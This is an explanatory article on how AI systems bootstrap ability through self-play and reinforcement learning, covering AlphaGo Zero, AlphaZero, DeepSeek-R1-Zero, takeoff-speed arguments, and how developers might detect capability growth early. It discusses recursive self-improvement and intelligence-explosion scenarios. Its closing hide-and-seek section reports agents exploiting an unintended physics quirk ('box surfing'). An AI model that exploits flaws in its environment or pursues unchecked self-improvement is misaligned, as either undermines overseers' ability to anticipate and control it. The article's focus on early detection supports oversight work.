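# How an AI system can bootstrap its intelligence from a training environment, and how its designers could notice in time

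## What it means for an AI to bootstrap itself from a training environment

An AI system bootstraps itself when it uses its current ability to produce the experience or training signal that makes it more able. The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go. It was given the rules but no records of human games, started with random moves, and practised only against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

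Growth of this kind is hard to plan for. People have some control over how fast a system learns when they supply its training material, but a system that produces its own material produces better material as it improves. Silver and Hassabis (2017) described this loop in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program. Each round of training made the program slightly stronger, which improved the games that the next round learned from.

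A training environment is everything a system learns from during training: data, tasks, rules, tools, other agents and the signal that scores its attempts. An environment described as "only the rules" can still provide a fair amount. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) lists what DeepMind built into AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi. The program could use perfect knowledge of the rules to simulate sequences of moves and to score finished games. Its network's structure matched the grid of the board, and the designers used the typical number of legal moves to set how much it explored at random. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the phrase "blank slate" for these reasons, and *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) adds his complaint that the system could not cope with variations of the game without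 more training. Marcus has a point, but a system can still bootstrap itself when people have supplied a great deal at the start, because bootstrapping means that the system's own ability drives the growth.

### How developers build a current model

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large formula whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, the model reads a vast amount of text and code and at each point predicts the next piece, or token. Its error is measured by the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. If the model typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight, the loss is about 2.08. The perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, is then 8, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it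 were choosing evenly among eight options. If the probability rises to one in four, the loss falls to about 1.39. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers usually fine-tune it on worked examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem, and a verifier, a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded, accepts two of them. The algorithm makes the reasoning in those two attempts more probable and the reasoning in the other six less probable. On the next pass, three attempts might succeed.

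DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, is a nearly pure example of this stage. It is now far from the strongest models, but DeepSeek published much of the recipe. The engineers started with a pretrained base model with 671 billion parameters and skipped the worked examples. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the reward came from simple rules that checked whether the answer matched, whether the code ran and whether the output had the required format. The source of the practice problems is unknown, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), so outsiders can see only part of the training environment. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) highlights the rise in the model's score from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition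 for high-school students.

During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment. A checkpoint can be the starting point for another stage of training. DeepSeek used checkpoints this way to make the finished R1, alternating between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Engineers can also test a checkpoint again months later to find out when the model gained an ability.

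Before release, the developer tests a late checkpoint on standard sets of problems and looks for harmful behaviour. Several companies also check whether the model has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which they have said they will act differently. Users then get access to the model, usually with its parameters frozen, so any later learning goes into a new version.

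### Compute, elicitation and recursive self-improvement

More computing power also makes models better, and those gains are easy to mistake for bootstrapping. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero a second time with a larger network, for about 40 days instead of three, on 29 million games of self-play instead of 4.9 million. In each run the program bootstrapped itself from random play, but the second program ended up stronger because DeepMind used more computing power to train it.

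To separate the two, we can ask how much of the system's growth would survive if we froze the copy that generates its practice material and kept training with the same compute. For pretraining on human text, all of it would survive, because the text never depended on the model. For self-play, very little should survive, because the system would soon learn all it could from a beginner's games. DeepMind ran a loosely related comparison when it trained the same network architecture on a fixed collection of human expert games. That player was stronger at first, but the self-taught player, whose supply of games kept growing, overtook it within 24 hours. This isn't a clean test, because expert games are very different from a frozen beginner's.

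A finished model can also perform better when it is used better, without any change to its parameters. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale of playing strength when it searched ahead through possible moves. The same network had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without any search. That is a gap of 2,130 points, and a gap of just 200 corresponds to a 75% chance of winning for the stronger player. Language models can similarly perform better with better prompts, tools and repeated attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better prompting, tools or fine-tuning.

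R1-Zero's AIME scores show how easily elicitation can be mistaken for learning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* attributes the rise from 71.0% to R1-Zero's best score, 86.7%, to a tweak in the reinforcement learning, with "majority voting" in brackets. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes majority voting as sampling 64 answers from the model and using the most common one. The model received no further training between the two scores, so the last 16 points came from elicitation, while the 55 points gained before them came from learning.

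Search that only helps a finished network play is elicitation, but it contributes to bootstrapping when its results are used to update the network's parameters. AlphaGo Zero's training, for example, taught the network to imitate the choices that the search had made.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which in turn build better ones. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement. In a weakly self-improving process, a constant outside force works on a pool of material whose parts reinforce each other, as when evolution works on genes or human brains work on culture. In a strongly self-improving process, the improvements make the improver itself more intelligent. AlphaGo Zero was mostly weakly self-improving. Its search grew stronger as the network inside it did, which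 is a little of the strong kind, but people wrote its learning algorithm, which stayed the same throughout training. The same is true of R1-Zero, and neither system designed a successor.

There are many types of self-improving software. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys them and defines the recursive type separately.

### Cases near the border

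A model can bootstrap itself by learning from its own filtered answers. While developing R1, DeepSeek had a partly trained model generate candidate answers, kept the best, and combined them with material unrelated to reasoning to make a training set of about 800,000 samples. The model could already produce the answers it learned from, so the filter is what adds information. Without it, the model would train on right and wrong answers in the proportions in which it already gives them, and there would be no reason to expect improvement. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in a set and writes ten independent answers to each. The filter will then find at least one correct answer for about 89% of the problems (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and training on those makes correct answers the norm. A model with a 1% chance would yield correct answers for only about 10% of the problems, and a model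 with no chance would yield none. This is bootstrapping because the model's present ability determines how much training material it produces, and it needs some ability to begin.

Whether a model that writes exercises for the next model is bootstrapping depends on what counts as "the system". DeepSeek used the reasoning of its large model to train several smaller ones, a technique called distillation. A small model that learns this way does not bootstrap, because its ability came from a different and stronger system. Distillation can still be the more effective method, and DeepSeek's distilled models did better than small models put through the same reinforcement learning. Now suppose that the student ends up stronger than its teacher and writes better exercises for a third model. Each model still inherits ability from the one before it, but the lineage as a whole bootstraps. If the models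 also take over the design of the training, the lineage becomes recursively self-improving, though there is no sharp point at which this happens. The sign to look for is that each generation gets better at producing the next one, and not only at whatever the exercises teach.

A child learning to read is bootstrapping, with a lot of help from teachers and from the people who wrote the books. The child picks up new words from simple sentences, and those words make it possible to read harder books. What the child can do today decides what the child can learn from tomorrow, while the brain's machinery for learning stays roughly the same. Yudkowsky described human culture in the same way, with knowledge making further knowledge easier to acquire on "essentially constant brainware". Pretraining a language model looks similar but generally isn't bootstrapping, because the model gets the next batch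 of text whether or not it could follow the last one. The child's ordinary progress shows that bootstrapping alone doesn't imply explosive speed.

### From the intelligence explosion to takeoff speeds

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument for expecting explosively fast self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to explain how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations often omit. The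 word "all" matters because the argument doesn't apply to a machine that surpasses everyone at Go but cannot design anything.

Yudkowsky asked what happens before that point. He used the term seed AI for "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". In the 2002 text, he wrote that nobody can rely on exponential growth from an unintelligent core, and that recursive self-improvement is a consequence of having a seed AI, not an easy way to get one. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, is less cautious. It describes a program that starts with minimal intelligence and evolves over many rewrites, which is close to the popular picture of a very simple program that rewrites itself up to genius. Yudkowsky expected a long early period in which the AI improves small parts of itself, against clear measures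 that programmers supply, while the programmers do nearly all the work that matters. Later it might make the same kinds of improvement as they do, but less well. He admitted that he had no idea where self-improvement becomes open-ended. He compared the problem to predicting the effect of toppling a domino, which depends on how the others stand and can't be worked out by studying the first one closely.

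AlphaGo Zero did become strong from an unintelligent core, but only at one game with fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, whereas his warning concerned general intelligence. R1-Zero started from a pretrained model that already had a lot of ability.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the speeds their names in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His clock starts when a machine matches human beings in general ability and stops when it is radically superintelligent. As *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group, sets it out, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. (AlphaGo Zero's three days have no place on this scale, because the program never had general ability.) Bostrom put the question as a ratio:

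rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given effort. If a laboratory doubles its effort while each further gain becomes twice as hard, growth continues at the old rate. Bostrom expected effort to rise steeply, first because a human-level machine would attract money and talent, and then because the system's own work would drive most of its improvement. He called the start of this second stage the crossover. He expected recalcitrance to fall or hold steady. He therefore thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

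The ratio is true by definition, so the argument depends on how its two parts change, and the reading group's guide presents the case for that as weak. Its example is Google. If Google makes its search 10% faster, its own staff benefit, but if they spend about 0.5% of their hours searching, the company saves only 0.05% of its working time. That feedback is far too weak to produce a crossover. In the discussion below the guide, one participant also challenged the idea that a new human-level machine would leap ahead by reading the whole internet, asking why it wouldn't have read most of it already while learning to read. The objection has held up, since developers start with pretraining, which is more or less that. Bostrom's case is stronger on the system's own labour, and people can measure how much of that labour there is at any given time.

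### When growth outpaces expectations

Engineers often report surprise, but a gain can be enormous and still be what everyone expected. Silver and colleagues used the word "surprisingly" for the 36 hours, but they were comparing that figure with the several months of training the earlier program had needed, not with a forecast. Growth verifiably outpaces expectations when a measurement exceeds a forecast recorded in advance for the same test under the same conditions. If DeepSeek had forecast 71% for single answers and then measured by majority vote, the result would have beaten the forecast by almost 16 points for reasons unrelated to training. Results can also fall short of forecasts. Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*), but none did.

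Gaps on the upside come in three forms, and invented numbers show the difference.

A system that bootstraps itself can improve at a faster rate than its developer forecast. Suppose a model's time horizon is one hour, meaning that it completes, at a stated success rate, tasks that take a skilled human an hour. The developer forecasts that this horizon will double every twelve months, but it doubles every four. After four months the forecast is about 1 hour 16 minutes and the measured horizon is 2 hours, a difference that a sceptic could attribute to noise. After a year the forecast is 2 hours and the measured horizon is 8. The gap widens for as long as the faster rate lasts, so noticing it is most valuable early, before most of the forecast error has built up.

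Bostrom described how such a change can go unnoticed. A system might have two parts, one full of specialised tricks and one that reasons generally, and always use whichever works better. Suppose the specialised part always scores 60, while the general part scores 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 at five successive checkpoints. The system's overall score is then 60, 60, 60, 80 and 100, which looks like a plateau followed by a sudden climb. But the general part improved at a constant rate, and a separate test of it would have shown this two checkpoints before the overall score moved.

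Another form is a jump in level. Suppose a developer expects 40, 42, 44 and 46 points at four checkpoints and measures 40, 42, 61 and 63. After the jump, the score still grows by two points per checkpoint, so it stays 17 points above the forecast. A forecaster who corrects the level will predict later scores accurately, but one who mistakes the 19-point jump for a new rate will predict 82 for the next checkpoint and see 65. One measurement after the break is not enough to distinguish a jump from a new rate. AlphaGo Zero is not an example of a jump, as *Learning to Play* (2026) repeats the original finding that its learning progressed smoothly throughout.

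The last form is an ability that nobody was testing for. For example, a developer might run thirty tests and find that every result is within three points of the forecast. A month after release, users discover that the model can do a task outside those tests in 70% of attempts. The developer has no forecast to compare with this result, unless it had stated in writing that the model had no significant abilities beyond the list. It can still run the missing test on saved checkpoints. If the results are 0%, 5%, 40% and 70%, the test would have detected the ability at a low level two checkpoints before the final one. R1-Zero is a mild real case. During training, it began to stop and reconsider what it had just written, often with the word "wait". DeepSeek called this an "aha moment". Its reward rules covered accuracy and format, and none of them mentioned reconsidering.

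## How a system improves by practising inside its environment

AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned different things, but both improved through the same loop. The system attempts a task, and something picks out attempts that are better than the system's usual ones. Training adjusts the parameters to make similar attempts more likely, and the next round starts from the improved system.

Improvement depends on selecting good outputs to train on. A verifier selects them by rejecting failures, and a search selects them by using far more computation on each decision than the system normally would. Training then makes the system do by default what it could previously do only occasionally or only slowly.

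### Why practice compounds and why it stalls

Gains compound when the improved system helps produce the next set of better attempts. Silver and colleagues contrast AlphaGo Zero with an earlier project on Atari video games, in which researchers trained a network to copy the choices of a search that made no use of the network. The search therefore never improved, and the network could only catch up with it. AlphaGo Zero used its network to guide the search, so whatever the network learned also improved the moves it would copy next.

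The loop stalls when there is nothing to pick out. This is easy to see in the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, called Group Relative Policy Optimization. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of DeepSeek's paper that appeared in Nature, give the formula. The model writes a group of answers to one question, each answer earns a reward, and the algorithm computes a score called the advantage:

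advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and one answer out of eight is correct. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question in that round. Only a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model still applies.

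If the model solves a task once in 100 attempts, a round of 8 attempts has a 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, chance of at least one success, so about twelve rounds in thirteen are wasted. With 256 attempts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or 92.4%, and an average round contains between two and three successes. The table gives the chance that a round contains both a success and a failure, which the algorithm needs.

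| Model's success rate | 8 attempts per round | 256 attempts per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 22.6% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 92.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 92.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The model needs 100 attempts per success on average whatever the size of the rounds, and 32 rounds of 8 attempts also have a 92.4% chance of containing a success if the model doesn't change between rounds. But the attempts within a round can run at the same time on different chips, so a developer with enough chips can use larger rounds to get past the stage where successes are rare much sooner.

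To see how improvement compounds, suppose, as a simplification, that every round with at least one success doubles the model's success rate. With 8 attempts per round, the model needs 13 rounds on average to go from 1% to 2%. It then needs about 7 more to reach 4%, fewer than 4 to reach 8%, 2 to reach 16%, and between 1 and 2 to reach 32%. The first doubling takes nearly half of the roughly 27 rounds. With 256 attempts per round, going from 1% to 32% takes about 5 rounds, but uses roughly 1,300 attempts instead of 210.

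A model learns as little from a task it solves 99% of the time as from one it solves 1% of the time, so it runs out of useful practice tasks as it improves. Developers then have to find harder tasks or have the system write them.

### AlphaGo Zero

Self-play avoids both kinds of stall. AlphaGo Zero's games had no draws, so one side won every game, even when both sides moved at random. The program could therefore start with no ability, whereas a language model that never solves a problem gets no signal from it. AlphaGo Zero's opponent also improved whenever the program did.

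However, self-play alone was not enough. Two earlier Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, also learned from games against themselves, and Silver and colleagues put both at a weak amateur level. Progress in computer Go had been so slow that when the first AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, experts expected grandmaster play to be at least ten years away, according to Aske Plaat's *Learning to Play*. AlphaGo Zero added a powerful way of finding better moves during training.

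AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with a value between −1 and +1 that estimates who will win. The program then runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game from the current position. During training, it explored 1,600 continuations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

In each exploration, the program walks down the tree and at every position picks the move with the highest sum of two numbers. The first is the average value of the positions already reached through that move. The second is a bonus that is large for moves the network gives a high probability and shrinks as the search tries them. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates most probable and shifts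 to others if those lead to poor positions.

For example, suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B a probability of 10%. The search begins with A but keeps finding that the opponent has a good reply, while the positions after B look better than expected. By the end, it has tried A 300 times, B 1,200 times and all other moves 100 times. In the opening part of the game, the program picks its move in proportion to these counts, so B now has a probability of 75%. This becomes the training target, along with the identity of the eventual winner. Training reduces the following quantity:

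loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if it lost, and v is the network's estimate of z. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player won, this term is 0.64; if the player lost, it is 1.44. The second term is a cross-entropy loss like the one in pretraining, but it compares the network's probabilities, p, with the search's, π, instead of with human text. The last term discourages large parameter values, which helps prevent the network from memorising its games.

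DeepMind also guarded against training the system on games from a weaker player. After every 1,000 training steps, the system saved a checkpoint and played it against the current best version for 400 games. The checkpoint replaced that version only if it won more than 55% of them. If the two were equally strong, this would happen only about 2% of the time, so few promotions would have been due to chance. The best version then played 25,000 games against itself to produce training data. At that rate, the 4.9 million games of the three-day run amount to 196 batches, or one every 22 minutes.

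After three hours, the program greedily captured stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, it showed a grasp of influence and territory. By 70 hours, long after it had surpassed the version that beat Lee Sedol, it was playing balanced games with several battles at once. But it learned about ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn, much later in training. Someone who judged its progress by the order in which people learn would have been misled.

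The separate 40-day run produced the strongest version, which beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used nearly the same algorithm but started from human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. The result suggests that the new program did not need human examples even at this level, although the two programs also differed in other ways.

The self-taught player's 100–0 win over the older AlphaGo is weaker evidence for self-play than it looks, because people had also improved the network design. To measure how much the design mattered, DeepMind trained four network designs on the same fixed collection of self-play games. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the older program's two networks into one added about 600 more. The match against a network of the same design that learned from human games is a much better test of self-play.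 The self-taught player won that match too, even though it was worse at predicting human experts' moves.

Even at the end of the 40 days, the network without its search was slightly weaker than the 2015 AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui. Adding the search raised its rating by more than 2,000 Elo points, so the search was still producing much better moves for the network to copy.

### AlphaZero and the meaning of "hours"

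AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and shogi, with separate training for each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that it surpassed the chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after less than 2. After 8 hours, it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Once fully trained, it lost none of 100 games to Stockfish and 8 of 100 to Elmo. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing better positions to examine. It also dropped the 55% test and used the latest network, which suggests that the loop doesn't need a formal test between rounds.

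These times are a poor measure of how much practice the program needed. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, to generate the games, and 64 second-generation ones for the training itself. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. The program played 44 million games in the full nine-hour chess run, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

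AlphaGo Zero's three days of training also depended on playing many games at once. If a game lasts about 200 moves, 4.9 million games at 0.4 seconds per move add up to more than 12 years of playing time, so about 1,500 games must have been running at any one time. Training times also vary between versions of the same system. In 2017, DeepMind gave 34 hours for AlphaZero's full Go training, while VentureBeat reported 13 days for the later version. Both gave 9 hours for chess. The number of games and the amount of computing power are better measures of how quickly such a system learns. Calendar time still matters to anyone who has to react, since a system with enough chips can get thousands of years of practice in a working day.

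### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

No known search method works as well for mathematical reasoning as tree search does for Go. DeepSeek instead had R1-Zero write many complete solutions and used a verifier to score them, giving equal weight to a correct result and the right format. At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. Over 10,400 steps, this comes to about 5.3 million attempts, close to the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run.

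R1-Zero's training signal was much less detailed than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaGo Zero received a corrected set of probabilities for every move, while R1-Zero received only a verdict on the final answer of a solution that was perhaps several thousand tokens long. The algorithm gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so it also rewards any blunders and detours in a correct one. The effect of rewarding these mistakes averages out only over many attempts.

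This makes the model's starting ability important. If a model had a 15.6% chance of solving each practice question on each attempt, matching the base model's score on AIME 2024, it would find at least one correct answer in 93% of its groups of 16 attempts. With a 1% chance, it would find one in only 15% of groups, and would learn from about 5 of the 32 questions in a step.

The January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, gives R1-Zero's final AIME score for single answers as 71.0%, but Guo and colleagues report 77.9% in Nature. The difference is about two of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, but it changes how much of the rise is attributed to learning and how much to majority voting. Based on the Nature figure, learning contributed about 62 points and majority voting only about 9.

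The engineers also caused some of the rise by doubling the limit on each answer's length, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, at step 8,200. Performance and answer length both jumped at that point. An answer that hits the limit before reaching its conclusion earns no reward for accuracy, so part of the jump may have come from letting the model finish its answers.

The model's answers grew steadily longer during training, although no reward favoured length. This was probably because longer attempts, with more checking and more alternatives, succeeded more often, so training kept selecting them. In DeepSeek's example of the "aha moment", the model is working on an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and goes back to the start. Guo and colleagues describe a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait" and present this as evidence of its "self-evolution".

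Reinforcement learning may not have created this behaviour. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, sampled answers from base models, including the one R1-Zero started from, and found that these models already sometimes stopped to reconsider. They also argued that a common form of the training algorithm artificially lengthens wrong answers, because it spreads the penalty for an error over all the tokens in the answer. The formula in the Nature paper doesn't show that step, so it is hard to say how much this affected R1-Zero.

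In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek reports that the base model's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add these answers on purpose. The base model had therefore seen many worked solutions, and could produce plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

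These results are modest by the standards of 2026. The strongest systems have moved on from competition problems with short numerical answers to research-level mathematics and long programming jobs. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because checking each attempt took too long. Reinforcement learning is now a major use of developers' computing power, and they fit curves to its gains, as they had long done for pretraining. But the leading companies publish few details of their training, so outsiders usually can't tell how much of a new model's ability came from reinforcement learning and how much from a better base model.

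### Does this training create ability or bring it out?

One view is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do. Guo and colleagues lean towards this view, concluding that pretrained checkpoints have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power unlock it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says reasoning models "don't learn how to think in a vacuum" but build on what pretraining taught them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights*. Neither remark shows whether reinforcement learning can also add new abilities.

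Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@1 shows how reliable the model is, while pass@k with a large k shows roughly which problems it can solve at all.

A trained model can score higher than its base model on a single attempt but lower when both get many attempts. For example, on a test of 100 problems, the base model might have a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 90 problems and no chance of solving the other 10. After reinforcement learning, the model might have an 80% chance per attempt on each of 70 problems and no chance on the other 30. On a single attempt, the base model scores 4.5% on average and the trained model 56%. With 256 attempts per problem, where one success is enough,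 the base model scores 90% and the trained model 70%. The base model takes the lead at 30 attempts. In this example, training raised the average single-attempt score about twelvefold, but left the model unable to solve 20 problems it could solve before.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning tasks. The trained versions solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The base models were already fairly likely to write the correct solutions that the trained models wrote. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

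This might happen because of how the loop works. If a method succeeds in only 1% of attempts, 85% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no success from it, so training usually doesn't reinforce it. Training also keeps strengthening methods that work more often, which can make the rare method even rarer.

Pass@k counts lucky guesses as solutions. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 256 times would get about 23% of the problems right. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning in most cases, so guessing is unlikely to explain everything. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems, even with very many attempts, when another model checked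 the reasoning as well as the answer. That result depends on how well the checking model can judge a proof, which is harder than checking a final answer.

Another objection is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. They report that the trained model reliably solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed at in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tasks, where it was already strong, pass@k with many attempts hardly improved or even fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had already learned from R1's reasoning through distillation, so the experiment doesn't show what long training can add to a raw base model.

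Failing every attempt also doesn't prove that a model has no ability. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence). As the first worked example showed, 1% is enough for the loop to start. So ProRL's result is strong evidence that training can turn a negligible ability into a dependable one, but not that the ability was absent before training.

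In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) got around this by teaching a model invented operations on strings of letters, which could not have appeared in its pretraining data. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations then enabled the model to handle longer combinations it had never practised. Training it on accepted solutions, without the full reinforcement learning, worked much less well. This is the clearest evidence that the loop can produce a new skill by combining existing ones, but the task was artificial, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

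Part of the dispute is about how likely a model must be to succeed before we say it already has an ability. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network gave some probability to every legal move, so in principle it could have played a perfect game by chance, and with enough attempts its pass@k would have been 100%. Nobody would say that DeepMind merely brought out an ability the network already had, because its chance of playing even a few dozen good moves in a row was negligible. A model's success within a million attempts is a poor guide to what it can do for a user, or when nobody is there to pick out the right answer.

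The experiments suggest that short training runs on familiar kinds of problem mostly make a model more reliable, while longer and more varied runs can also teach it to combine its skills into new ones. Most of the public evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, so the balance between these two effects could be different at the frontier.

This balance affects how much warning a developer gets. If training mainly brings out existing ability, testing the base model with many attempts will reveal much of what the finished model can do. If the base model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, it takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a success, which is affordable for a short mathematics problem but expensive for a task that takes hours. If training combines old skills into new ones, the finished model might succeed at a task that the base model failed in all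 300 attempts.

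## What the environment supplies and where it sets a ceiling

A system that learns by practice needs its training environment to supply tasks of the right difficulty, a signal that distinguishes success from failure, and variety. If any of these runs out, the system stops improving, even if the developer keeps adding computing power.

A model can run out of puzzles of useful difficulty when the set is fixed. Suppose a developer has 1,000 puzzles, and a model starts with a 50% chance of solving each one. With 8 attempts per puzzle, about 992 puzzles produce both successes and failures, a mix the learning algorithm needs. Later, the model solves 900 of the puzzles 99% of the time and never solves the other 100. Only about 70 puzzles now produce a mixed result on each pass through the set. Once the model solves the 900 puzzles 99.9% of the time, only about 7 do. Each pass still uses as much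 computing power as before, and nearly all of it is wasted. The model might be able to learn the last 100 puzzles if it could first practise on slightly easier ones, but the set has none at that level.

A model stops getting a useful training signal when the checker can no longer tell better work from worse. Suppose people score a model's essays and can tell a poor essay from a decent one but not a good essay from an excellent one. The model will stop improving at around "good", because every essay beyond that gets much the same score. In many fields, no reliable signal is easy to get at any level. Programs can test code, for example, but none can reliably judge whether a business plan is sound.

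A lack of variety is harder to notice because the scores keep rising. If every practice maze has its exit in the top right corner, a model can raise its success rate by learning to head for that corner, while learning very little about mazes.

People can add tasks to a fixed environment, but only as fast as they can make them. Alternatively, other learners can provide the difficulty, or the system can generate its own tasks.

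### Hide-and-seek

AlphaGo Zero's opponent improved whenever the program did, so its games never became too easy. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI tested what this kind of competition could produce in a simulated physical world. They put a team of one to three hiders against a team of one to three seekers in an arena with three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. The players could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

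A game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders earned +1 when all of them were hidden from the seekers and −1 otherwise, while the seekers earned the opposite. A player that strayed too far outside the 18-metre square lost 10 points. Players earned no reward for using the boxes or ramps.

The players developed six strategies in turn, each making the other team's task harder. The first five counts below are approximate figures from the study, and the last is from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

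| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Early games | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
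| 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. The fifth, which they called box surfing, was to ride on a box. It worked because of how they had programmed movement. A player could push itself in any direction even when it wasn't touching the ground, and if it was holding the box beneath it, the box moved too. OpenAI admits that it did not know the environment supported some of the strategies. About 270 million games passed between the fourth strategy and the fifth, well over twice as many as it took to produce the first four. Anyone who had stopped the experiment during that time would probably have concluded that the players had nothing left to learn from the environment.

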